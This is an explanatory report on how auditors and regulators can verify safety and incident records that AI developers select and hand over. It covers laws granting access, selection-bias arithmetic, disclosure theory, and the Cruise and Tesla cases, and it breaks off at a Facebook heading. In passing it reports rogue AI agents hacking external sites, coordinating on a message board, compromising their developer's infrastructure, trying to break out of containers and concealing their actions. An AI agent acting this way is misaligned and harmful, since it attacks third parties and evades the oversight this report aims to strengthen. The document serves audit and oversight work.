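# Verifying data that AI developers select and supply to auditors

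## What AI developers hand over and who relies on it

Verifying developer-supplied data means checking records about an AI system that its *developer*, the company that built it, chose and handed over. The records describe how much computing power went into a model, what went wrong while it ran, and how it did in safety tests. A *verifier* is any outside party that checks the data, whether an auditor, an evaluation body, a regulator or a researcher. Insurers, investors, customers and legislators rely on the same records through what verifiers publish. The main difficulty is that a developer can supply only true records and still leave a false impression, because it left out records that would have corrected it.

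### The records

Compute figures give the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some statutes apply only above a set number, 10²⁶ in New York and Illinois, and the developer calculates the total. National Law Review's compliance guide *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to record their computing assumptions in a coverage memorandum. If a regulator later asks why a company thought it was exempt, it will probably receive that memorandum. The total must include the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A company could therefore report every listed run correctly and still wrongly place itself below the threshold by omitting one.

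Incident records are logs and reports of things that went wrong. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that rogue OpenAI agents (models that act through software tools) carried out a series of hacks, including one that targeted an Australian government website. A full count of such cases would have to rely largely on OpenAI's own logs. To interpret that count, an outsider would need to know which logs OpenAI searched and what it counted as a case.

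Safety test results show what a model can do (help with hacking, say, or with dangerous biology) and whether it misbehaves. Developers often publish them in a "system card", the report released with a new model, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that details of how they reached the results can be scant. Outside evaluators also run tests, under conditions they have to negotiate with the developer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release. It reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which evaluators disclose their working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio's findings are its own work, but OpenAI's timetable limited what it could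 look for.

### Why outsiders depend on the developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. It starts from the premise that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Publishing everything would help thieves and attackers as well as the public. But what developers do publish rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

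Outsiders depend even more on the developer's data when a model is used internally. A developer may use a model for months on its own research and code before releasing it to customers, or never release it at all, and Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise in either case. Outsiders can test a public product themselves and compare results, but with an internal model, the developer's logs may be the only record of what happened.

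Auditors usually get access to non-public material through contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed this to the companies having all the bargaining power. In September 2026, however, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's, which should let them look for records as well as receive them. Even so, Brundage and colleagues judge that audits capable of ruling out serious deception by a developer are not yet feasible, though they want them built.

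### Accuracy, completeness and three kinds of fault

The *supplied dataset* is the set of records that the developer hands over. The *full record* is everything that bears on the question, whether or not the verifier sees it. The *selection rule* is the search, filter, date range or personal judgement that determined which parts of the full record went into the supplied dataset. A selection rule may not be intended to mislead, and often nobody writes it down. For example, an engineer applies one by searching a log for a phrase and exporting the matches.

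A supplied dataset is *accurate* if each record in it correctly states what happened, and *complete* if it includes everything relevant from the full record. Suppose a developer's systems logged 40 occasions in one quarter when an AI agent reached a computer it had no permission to use, and the developer hands over records of 12 of them. The verifier checks all 12 against the original logs and finds each one correct, so accuracy is 12 out of 12. Completeness is 12 out of 40, or 30%, but the verifier can't calculate that because the 12 records don't show how many occasions were logged in total.

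Data that an AI developer selects and supplies can mislead a verifier through fabrication, error or selection. Fabrication means that someone invented or altered a record to deceive. An error is an honest mistake, such as a wrong date or a misread unit. Selection means that the records are sound but the verifier received a misleading subset of them. Comparing records with the original evidence tends to expose fabrication and error, but even a careful comparison will not expose selection, because nothing is wrong with any record the verifier received.

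Selection does the most harm when a record's chance of being supplied depends on what the record shows, which causes *selection bias*. If the 28 missing incidents were left out at random, the other 12 would still give a fair idea of how serious a typical incident was, though not of how many there were. But if the engineer's export skipped every case still under investigation, the most serious incidents may well be missing, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

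### What the rules let a verifier ask for

Most of the rules that now govern frontier developers require them to produce documents, but fewer give outsiders any say over which ones. Without that say, a verifier has to accept the dataset as supplied and cannot test for selection by the developer.

Under California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, the state relies on information that AI developers supply. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, developers devise their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Developers must publish a safety framework, which is a written account of how they manage catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. The law does not require an outside audit. The state can question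 what a developer tells it, but the developer writes the first account and decides what to include.

New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The frameworks and transparency reports it requires are identical to California's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A large developer's transparency report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer decides which tests to run and then which findings to summarize, so a reader of the summary relies on both choices. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has section headings for transparency, reporting, registration and rulemaking, but none for audits.

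In New York, however, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the large developers and can make rules, which may allow it to specify in more detail what they must file. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the office will review the frameworks with a research centre at Binghamton University, which will also evaluate advanced AI systems independently. Testing a public model produces evidence that no developer selected, but it doesn't give access to internal logs, so for those New York will depend on what developers file.

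The White House accord relies on private auditors and has no legal force. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the one-page document with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It asks each company for internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to receive the reports. It sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* points out.

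On 3 December, the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Since each company hires its own auditor, their contract will determine whether the auditor can choose records or only receive them.

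Illinois is the first US state to give auditors of AI developers a legal right to see the developers' materials. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. California and New York have no such requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the Act.

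This gives the auditor a limited right to ask for materials. The text does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to read materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. An auditor who can read a log but not copy it will struggle to compare it later with a list from another source. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, though it is not allowed to tie the fee to the result.

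The Illinois auditor checks compliance only with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the safety framework, the transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and false statements. The duty to report serious incidents is in Section 15, so an auditor would examine incidents mainly through the framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. The Act is not entirely consistent on this point, because Section 17, which sets out when a federal law can substitute for the Illinois one, treats audits of incident reporting as part of what an equivalent law must require.

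The auditor's report must describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed. The Act does not expressly require the report to list what the auditor requested but did not receive, although the general auditing standards that the Act invokes might. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. "Misleading" seems broad enough to cover a slanted selection of true records, but the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that filtered its records carelessly would probably claim this exemption.

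Other state measures govern who may act as a verifier. California's AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from doing audits, while SB 813 starts a process for writing auditors' standards, according to the advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. A better-qualified auditor may ask better questions, but a licence does not by itself give the auditor access to a developer's files.

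A proposal in Congress would give verifiers more access than Illinois does. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill in Representative Jay Obernolte's name with a draft dated 22 July 2026, would have federally licensed verification organizations assess the very largest developers and report at least every six months. A developer would have to give them timely access "upon request" to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, and narrowly tailor any security rules it imposed. The verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on scope, access or information. With access to staff and systems, a verifier could ask an engineer how a log search worked and then run a different one.

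Of the rules already in force, the European Union's AI Act gives developers the least choice over what to hand over, though it gives this power to a public authority, not to private auditors. Article 91 lets the European Commission request a general-purpose model's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 101 allows fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a developer can be fined for leaving records out even if every record it supplied is true. The Commission still has to know enough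 to frame the request and to notice when something is missing.

Private verifiers have a weaker position in Europe. The EU AI Act recommends that large developers bring in outside evaluators but does not require it, NPR reports. The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show compliance, calls for signatories to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. It exempts some developers, including those that searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator.

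## How true records can give a false picture

A record reaches a verifier only if the developer logs it, keeps it, finds it in a search, and approves its release. Harmful and harmless records can have different chances of passing each step, and small differences can add up to a large selection bias.

### Where selection enters

Records can be incomplete before a developer selects any of them, because its systems may not have logged everything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an evaluation group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, each the log of one agent's run. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers (the isolated environments in which the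 agents worked) had reset. An unknown fraction ended early. The gaps seem unintentional, but they may not be random. If an agent's attempts to break out tend to crash its container, the log will be missing the activity that matters most to an auditor.

A record can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, describe a tool that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses and stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. For 74 addresses it returned exactly that amount, so it may have captured only the beginning of their contents. A digital signature on such a record proves that nobody altered it, but the record is evidence only about the part the tool read.

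Developers delete some records later, when a retention period ends. If a developer deletes logs after 30 days, staff who notice an incident within a week still have all of its logs, but staff who notice it after two months have none from its first weeks. Staff probably take longest to notice incidents in which an agent concealed its actions, so routine deletion would remove records of those incidents more often than records of others.

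Which surviving records anyone finds depends on the search terms. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains. This search favours agents that joined the attack over agents that only talked to them. An estimate of how many agents took part, based on this set, would probably be too high, so selection can also make a developer look worse than it is. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts that it found with a simpler search for any mention of the message board where the agents had coordinated.

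Date windows can mislead in the same way. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July 2026, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July. METR disclosed these limits, so its readers can allow for them. A window can exclude incidents by accident, as when an engineer exports "the last full quarter" without knowing what falls outside it, or deliberately, if someone who already knows when the incidents happened chooses dates that leave them out.

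Developers also choose which runs to report. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can train many plausible models and present the one that suits it, and that this can pass even an audit that includes the code and training data.

If the verifier sees the original records, as METR did, redaction affects its readers more than the verifier itself. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether the passages withheld as sensitive were also the damaging ones.

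A developer may withdraw a test result after finding a fault in the test. If staff look for faults only when a result is bad, they will remove the bad results of faulty tests but keep the good ones, even though they had a sound reason for every withdrawal.

Logging gaps, deletion schedules, search terms and date windows can bias a dataset without anyone intending or noticing it. People choose runs, redact passages and withdraw results deliberately, but they may have honest reasons. A verifier can therefore ask how the developer selected its records without accusing it of bad faith.

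### How far selection can shift a rate

Let r be the share of harmful records in the full record. Let a be the probability that the developer supplies a given harmful record, and b the probability that it supplies a given harmless one. The share of harmful records that the verifier sees is then, on average:

observed share = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

Suppose the full record has a million transcripts, of which 2% are harmful. The developer supplies 20% of the harmful transcripts (4,000 of 20,000) and 60% of the harmless ones (588,000 of 980,000). The verifier finds that 4,000 of the 592,000 transcripts it receives are harmful, or about 0.7%, which is about a third of the true rate.

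Small differences in selection can produce a gap between 0.2 and 0.6 without anyone trying to hide evidence. If a harmful record has an 80% chance of getting past each of seven selection points and a harmless one has a 93% chance, their chances of passing all seven are 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, and 0.93⁷, or about 0.60. A manager who looked at any one point might see nothing wrong with it.

For a given true rate, the observed share depends only on the ratio of a to b. If a developer supplies one record in a hundred, but harmful and harmless records are equally likely to be included, the share will be right on average. If the two probabilities are reversed, to 0.6 for harmful records and 0.2 for harmless ones, a true rate of 2% would look like 5.8%. A search for signs of intrusion would be expected to overstate the rate in this way.

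Checking more records doesn't help if the developer selected them all by the same rule. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n records is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives this margin for samples from the 592,000 supplied transcripts.

| Transcripts checked | Harmful ones expected | 95% interval for the harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.17% to 1.18% |
| 10,000 | 68 | 0.52% to 0.84% |
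| 100,000 | 676 | 0.62% to 0.73% |

None of these intervals contains the true rate of 2%, and they narrow around 0.7% as the sample grows. A verifier who checked only 100 transcripts would probably find one harmful transcript or none, and would rightly be cautious about drawing conclusions. Reading all 592,000 would eliminate sampling error, but the verifier would still report 0.7%.

If the verifier knew the ratio of b to a, it could undo the distortion by multiplying the observed odds by that ratio. But it can't work out the ratio from the supplied records. With an observed share of 0.68%, a ratio of 1 would mean a true rate of 0.68%, a ratio of 3 would mean 2%, and a ratio of 10 would mean 6.4%.

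### Why silence can count as bad news

A verifier might still learn something from what the developer leaves out. The economic theory of this goes back to *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981). In Milgrom's model, a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each piece but can't misreport any, and he earns more if the buyer orders more. The buyer knows all this. In equilibrium, the salesman conceals nothing that would affect the order.

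Suppose a developer's agents break their rules in 1%, 2%, 3% or 4% of runs, and the verifier considers the four rates equally likely. If no developer disclosed its rate, the verifier would assume the average, 2.5%. A developer at 1% or 2% would look better by disclosing its rate, so it does. The verifier can work this out, so it takes silence to mean 3% or 4%, an average of 3.5%. A developer at 3% then has a reason to disclose too. Only a developer at 4% has nothing to gain, so the verifier takes silence to mean 4%. Economists call this process unravelling.

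In Milgrom's general proof, the salesman can always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either. The buyer therefore ends up with the same estimate as under full disclosure.

The assumption that the sender can't lie fits an AI developer facing a verifier fairly well. Chou and colleagues also assume that developers avoid outright lies for fear of penalties, and a verifier can catch some lies by checking records against the original evidence.

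The assumption that disclosure does no harm is weaker. Disclosure can reveal a developer's trade secrets, and publishing details of an attack can help the next attacker. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, used this kind of harm to explain why managers disclose selectively. A developer facing such harm may keep quiet even if its results are good.

The theory also assumes that the sender knows what the audience wants. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) relaxes this assumption. An AI developer may not know whether a high score on a hacking test will impress customers or alarm a regulator. For the theory to hold, the receiver must also act on its suspicion. Milgrom's buyer does so by ordering less, but an auditor whom the developer chose and pays may find it harder to assume the worst about a missing file.

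Milgrom's most demanding assumption is that the buyer can detect concealment, and so can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom acknowledged that this was extreme. He suggested a more realistic model, in which the buyer doesn't know how many pieces of data the salesman holds, but left it for others to develop. AI verifiers usually don't know how many pieces of data the developer holds.

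### When the verifier doesn't know what exists

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) models a manager who may or may not have evidence to disclose. Investors know the probability that the manager has evidence, but when the manager discloses nothing, they can't tell whether the evidence is unfavourable or doesn't exist. A manager with unfavourable evidence can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one with none.

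A small example shows how much protection this gives. Suppose a developer has run a certain safety test with probability p, and that its score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The developer will disclose a score only if it beats the verifier's estimate after silence, and a rational verifier takes that into account. The two fit together at a threshold of:

t = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

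If p is 75%, the threshold is about 33. A developer that scored 10 stays silent, and the verifier treats it as if it had scored 33. If p is 99%, the threshold falls to about 9, and at 100% it is zero, so the developer discloses every score. Proof that a test took place, such as a bill for computing time, therefore helps the verifier a lot, even if it doesn't show the result.

Dye's model fits AI developers better than Milgrom's does, but it treats p, the probability that a developer has evidence, as fixed. A developer can lower p by not running a test or not logging what its agents do, and can then truthfully say that it has no evidence.

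Leaks can expose a developer that hides bad news, but they can also increase the reward for hiding it. In Schaefer's (2022) extension of Dye's model, bad news is harder to hide when leaks are more likely, but investors also think better of a firm that has stayed silent with no leak. Managers whose bad news hasn't leaked therefore gain more by withholding it. If AI companies had many whistleblowers, a year with no bad news disclosed or leaked might reassure verifiers more than it should.

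Dye's manager has a single piece of evidence, whereas AI developers have millions of records and can choose among them. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) studies this case, using a sender who can drop any records but can't invent any, and a receiver who doesn't know how many the sender started with. The sender's best strategy is to imitate someone with better results, by dropping just enough records to make the rest look like that person's complete dataset.

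When harmful events are rare, a developer can understate their rate by withholding a small share of its records, which is hard to detect. Suppose 2,000 of a developer's 100,000 transcripts are harmful, and it wants the harmful rate to appear to be 1%. It can supply all 98,000 harmless transcripts and 990 of the harmful ones, for a total of 98,990. A verifier could notice the change in size only by knowing to within about 1% how many transcripts there should have been. The 990 harmful transcripts also make the developer look candid, but a verifier shouldn't take their presence as a sign that it has supplied every harmful transcript.

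Gao found that senders gain more from imitation when the receiver is less certain how much data they have, and that imitation disappears if the receiver knows the amount. Honest senders with little data lose most, because receivers suspect them even though they disclose everything. A small, careful AI company may therefore have good reason to want auditors to check that it has disclosed all its data.

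Two of Gao's assumptions fit AI developers less well. The receiver in the model knows what data each possible state of the world would produce, but verifiers have little experience of how often a normal agent breaks its rules, which makes imitation easier. The model also has no penalty for omitting records. The European Commission can fine a developer for supplying incomplete information, which would change the developer's incentives, at least when the Commission has a realistic chance of finding out.

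### When a hand-picked sample helps

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) proves that a verifier can be better off with a sample the developer has picked than with a random one. The paper compares giving an evaluator n observations drawn at random with letting an interested party pick the n highest out of a larger number, k. In the simplest version, the evaluator sees one observation, which equals the true quality plus random noise. The evaluator knows k and the distribution of the noise.

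When a developer reports only the highest of k draws, the reported value is higher on average, but an evaluator who knows k can subtract the expected increase. The precision of the corrected estimate then depends on how widely the highest draw varies. If the noise is normal (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten draws is on average 1.54 above the true quality, with a standard deviation of only 0.59. After subtracting 1.54, the evaluator has a more precise estimate than a random draw would give. With exponential noise, which has a fatter upper tail, the highest of ten draws has a standard deviation of about 1.24, compared with 1 for a random draw, so the evaluator's estimate is less precise.

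Whether a larger k helps the evaluator depends on how log(−log F(x)) curves, where F(x) is the probability that the noise is below x. A larger k always helps if the function curves downwards, as with normal noise, and always hurts if it curves upwards, as with exponential noise. The function is a straight line only for the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, and selection then makes no difference. As k grows without limit, an evaluator facing normal noise learns the true quality exactly.

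Letting the sender choose can also save the evaluator effort. Candidates in France's agrégation, a competitive examination for teachers, draw two subjects and present the one they prefer. Di Tillio and colleagues show that if evidence takes much effort to read but little to collect, one hand-picked item can serve the evaluator better than a random sample of any size, because the sender then has a reason to collect a lot. This approach might appeal to an AI verifier with four days for testing.

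But the result depends on the evaluator knowing k, and AI verifiers seldom know how many runs, prompts or saved versions of a model a developer tried. Di Tillio and colleagues find that a little uncertainty about k does little harm, but that more uncertainty tends to hurt the evaluator. They leave the full analysis as an open problem. An evaluator who doesn't expect selection can do much worse. In the example with normal noise, an evaluator who mistakes the best of ten for a random draw overrates quality by 1.54 standard deviations. As k grows, such an evaluator accepts almost everything.

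Many AI records also lack the continuous noise that the theorems require. If a verifier asks for 100 transcripts out of 10,000 and each is either harmful or harmless, the developer can supply 100 harmless ones whether 2% or 99% of the full record is harmful. The verifier learns almost nothing from them, even if it knows that the full record contains 10,000 transcripts. The theorems about random draws also assume that the draws are independent once the true quality is fixed. In the Hugging Face attack, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on the same board, so one agent's actions often depended on what another had written.

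A search of AI logs often resembles truncation more than picking the best n of k. Truncation means that the evaluator sees only observations above or below a fixed cut-off, as when an engineer exports every incident below a certain severity. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, with normal noise, a tighter cut-off harms the evaluator whether it removes high or low observations. Picking the best has a different effect because the best of ten draws rises or falls with the true quality. A fixed cut-off stays where it is, so the remaining observations look much the same whether quality is high or low.

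A verifier can learn more about what the records cover by asking for a statement of scope with them. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend one for every record on which an audit's conclusion depends. It states whether the observation finished, which population the record came from, and what the developer excluded and why. Without it, they would not let an auditor use the record to support a conclusion about anything beyond what it directly covers. The developer also writes this statement, so it can be false. But if a developer drops 1,010 harmful transcripts and then declares that the remaining 98,990 are all there were, it has told a specific lie, which a verifier can try to disprove.

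## Cases in which self-supplied evidence misled regulators and researchers

Companies have supplied misleading evidence for different reasons. Cruise, a robotaxi company, admitted to giving a federal regulator a false report to influence an investigation. Facebook blamed a technical error for a large omission from data it gave to academics. Tesla's crash counts are incomplete because its cars can't always transmit crash data. A regulator held the full list of antidepressant trials, so researchers could measure how much the published trials misled readers.

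### Cruise's account of a robotaxi crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise briefed several public bodies the next day, but most of them still did not know about the dragging afterward.

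The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires a written report within a day of such a crash, covering events before, during and after it. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, the company filed this report on 3 October and a ten-day update on 11 October. Neither mentioned that the car had moved again after its first stop. Cruise first described the dragging in an update on 3 November.

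California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the car's permit, met Cruise on 3 October. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise disputes this. Most of its employees at the meeting recalled showing a full 45-second video, though a poor internet connection interrupted it, and one employee agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the presenter's computer did not settle the question. Cruise spoke by phone with the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Cruise's employee remembered offering to show the video, but an analyst stated in a declaration to the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) that the employee made no such offer. Both sides agree that Cruise didn't mention the dragging in either conversation.

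Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that it and its owner General Motors had hired. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the briefings, and that one of the company's lawyers had called it the "biggest issue candidly" while preparing for NHTSA. The same lawyer was among those who had to approve the one-day report, which was drafted by a paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging. The reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed whether to add the dragging.

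The ten-day report was wrong for a more ordinary reason. The paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the incident, and in particular on the pedestrian. One replied "unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal thought he meant the incident as well, and filed a report, which nobody reviewed, stating that there were no updates.

Cruise also had six versions of the video, according to Luu's notes on the investigation. They ran from 3 to 45 seconds, and only the longest shows the dragging. Journalists saw one that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. Every frame in the shorter videos was genuine, but their end times excluded the dragging. The journalists didn't know that their video had left anything out, whereas METR's readers knew which dates its investigation of OpenAI's agents covered.

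NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise. CalMatters (2023) reported that the DMV then learned of the second movement from NHTSA. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials had spotted that movement on 3 October. Their video played without a fault, and they watched it as many as six times. One asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it.

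The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), officials noted that a company can break the commission's rules by omitting essential facts, even without intending to mislead. They counted 15 days in which the commission had lacked a full account. Cruise paid $7,500 for each day, or $112,500 in total, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum penalty. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

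NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million and required it to start reporting how many vehicles it ran and how many miles they drove in each zip code. This gave the agency a total to compare crash counts with. Cruise checked its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four more, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and a habit of letting the video "speak for itself". The firm had not interviewed the regulators. Cruise accepted its conclusions and apologized, and several senior staff left, including the chief executive.

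Ten months later, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise has therefore admitted concealment in its written report to NHTSA, but nobody has proved that it meant to hide the dragging from the DMV.

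NHTSA received the full video about an hour before the written report, so it could have caught the omission on the first afternoon by *vouching*, which means checking an item from the supplied dataset against original evidence. The California agencies had no copy of the video to compare with what Cruise told them. They could have asked for a file they could replay themselves, running from before the first impact until a person moved the car, so that Cruise could not choose where it ended.

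### Crashes missing from Tesla's data

NHTSA also relied on Tesla's written accounts of crashes when it investigated Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. For 446 of them, the agency studied video, data logs and the cars' event recorders in detail. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had Tesla's videos and logs for only some of the crashes.

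Tesla didn't know about every crash. A car can report a crash only if it has a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna. Even then, Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. Most of the missing crashes are therefore probably mild, but a severe crash can also go unreported if it breaks the antenna.

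Suppose a fleet of cars has 1,000 police-reported crashes in a billion miles, or one per million miles. If its maker counts only the 18% in which an airbag deployed, it will report 180 crashes, or one per 5.6 million miles. A reader who compared that with another maker's count of all police-reported crashes would think the fleet 5.6 times as safe as it is. The factor for Tesla may differ, because the 18% is a figure for all makes of car and Tesla also counts deployments of other devices. Tesla typically publishes its crash rates as miles driven per deployment, so a careful reader can see that they leave out crashes without one.

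The gap can also make Tesla look worse than its competitors in a simple count of reports. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes, and many customers presumably don't. NHTSA therefore examined not only crash rates but also how individual crashes had happened and whether an attentive driver could have avoided them.

Some of the crashes NHTSA studied also had gaps in their data. The detailed study included 143 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, but only 109 had enough data to show how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of these, or 54%, it had been visible for at least five seconds. Depending on the other 34 crashes, the share for all 143 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%. Even at 41%, many drivers would have had time to react.

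NHTSA discovered the gap in Tesla's data through reports from other sources, which included crashes that occurred with Autopilot on but that Tesla's own system had never detected. By then Tesla had recalled all its cars with Autopilot, in December 2023, over weak safeguards against inattentive driving. In its recall filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened a new one into whether the recall had worked, according to its *EA22002 Close Resume*. It treated the missing crashes as a limit of Tesla's measurements and did not accuse the company of hiding them.

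*Tracing*, which means checking whether items from an independent source appear in the supplied dataset, would have measured this gap. NHTSA could have taken every police report of a Tesla crash in one state over one month and looked for each crash in Tesla's data. The share it found would have shown roughly how complete the data were for police-reported crashes. A police report may not show whether Autopilot was on, so for the crashes missing from Tesla's data, the agency would also have needed data from the cars' own recorders.

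### The crash file in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides. Police and lawyers for the victims wanted the Tesla's "collision snapshot", a file showing what its cameras and sensors had detected just before the crash. A Tesla technician copied other data from the car onto a police officer's thumb drive, but Tesla maintained that it could not find the snapshot.

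The police investigation and the early part of the lawsuit went ahead without the crash data. The victims' lawyers then had an expert copy the Tesla's Autopilot computer, and a hacker who specialized in damaged Teslas found the data in the copy within minutes. According to FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025), which quotes The Washington Post, the data were marked for deletion. The hacker also found confirmation that Tesla had received the data moments after the crash. Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reports that the car uploaded the data within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy.

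Tesla also had to withdraw an employee's testimony that he never switched on the Autopilot computer during the police inspection. The company acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data at that time, as Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (2025). Switching on the computer risked starting automatic processes, such as a software update, that might overwrite the evidence.

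In August 2025, a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million in a verdict on Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings to drivers. The jury did not decide whether Tesla had hidden data. Tesla had denied nearly all the claims in the lawsuit (Fortune, 2025). It told the court that it had made a mistake about the missing file and had honestly believed it didn't have the data. Electrek calls Tesla's conduct deception. The forensic evidence shows that Tesla had received the file but doesn't explain why it told the police and the lawyers otherwise.

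The car's computer served as an *independent index*, a list of events or records made by a person or process other than the one that selected the supplied dataset. Tesla had designed the computer, but nobody at Tesla had chosen which traces of the upload would survive on it. If the police had copied its memory before anyone switched it on, they could have asked Tesla in 2019 for a specific file by name and upload time. It would have been much harder for Tesla to answer that it could find nothing.

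### Facebook's data for academics

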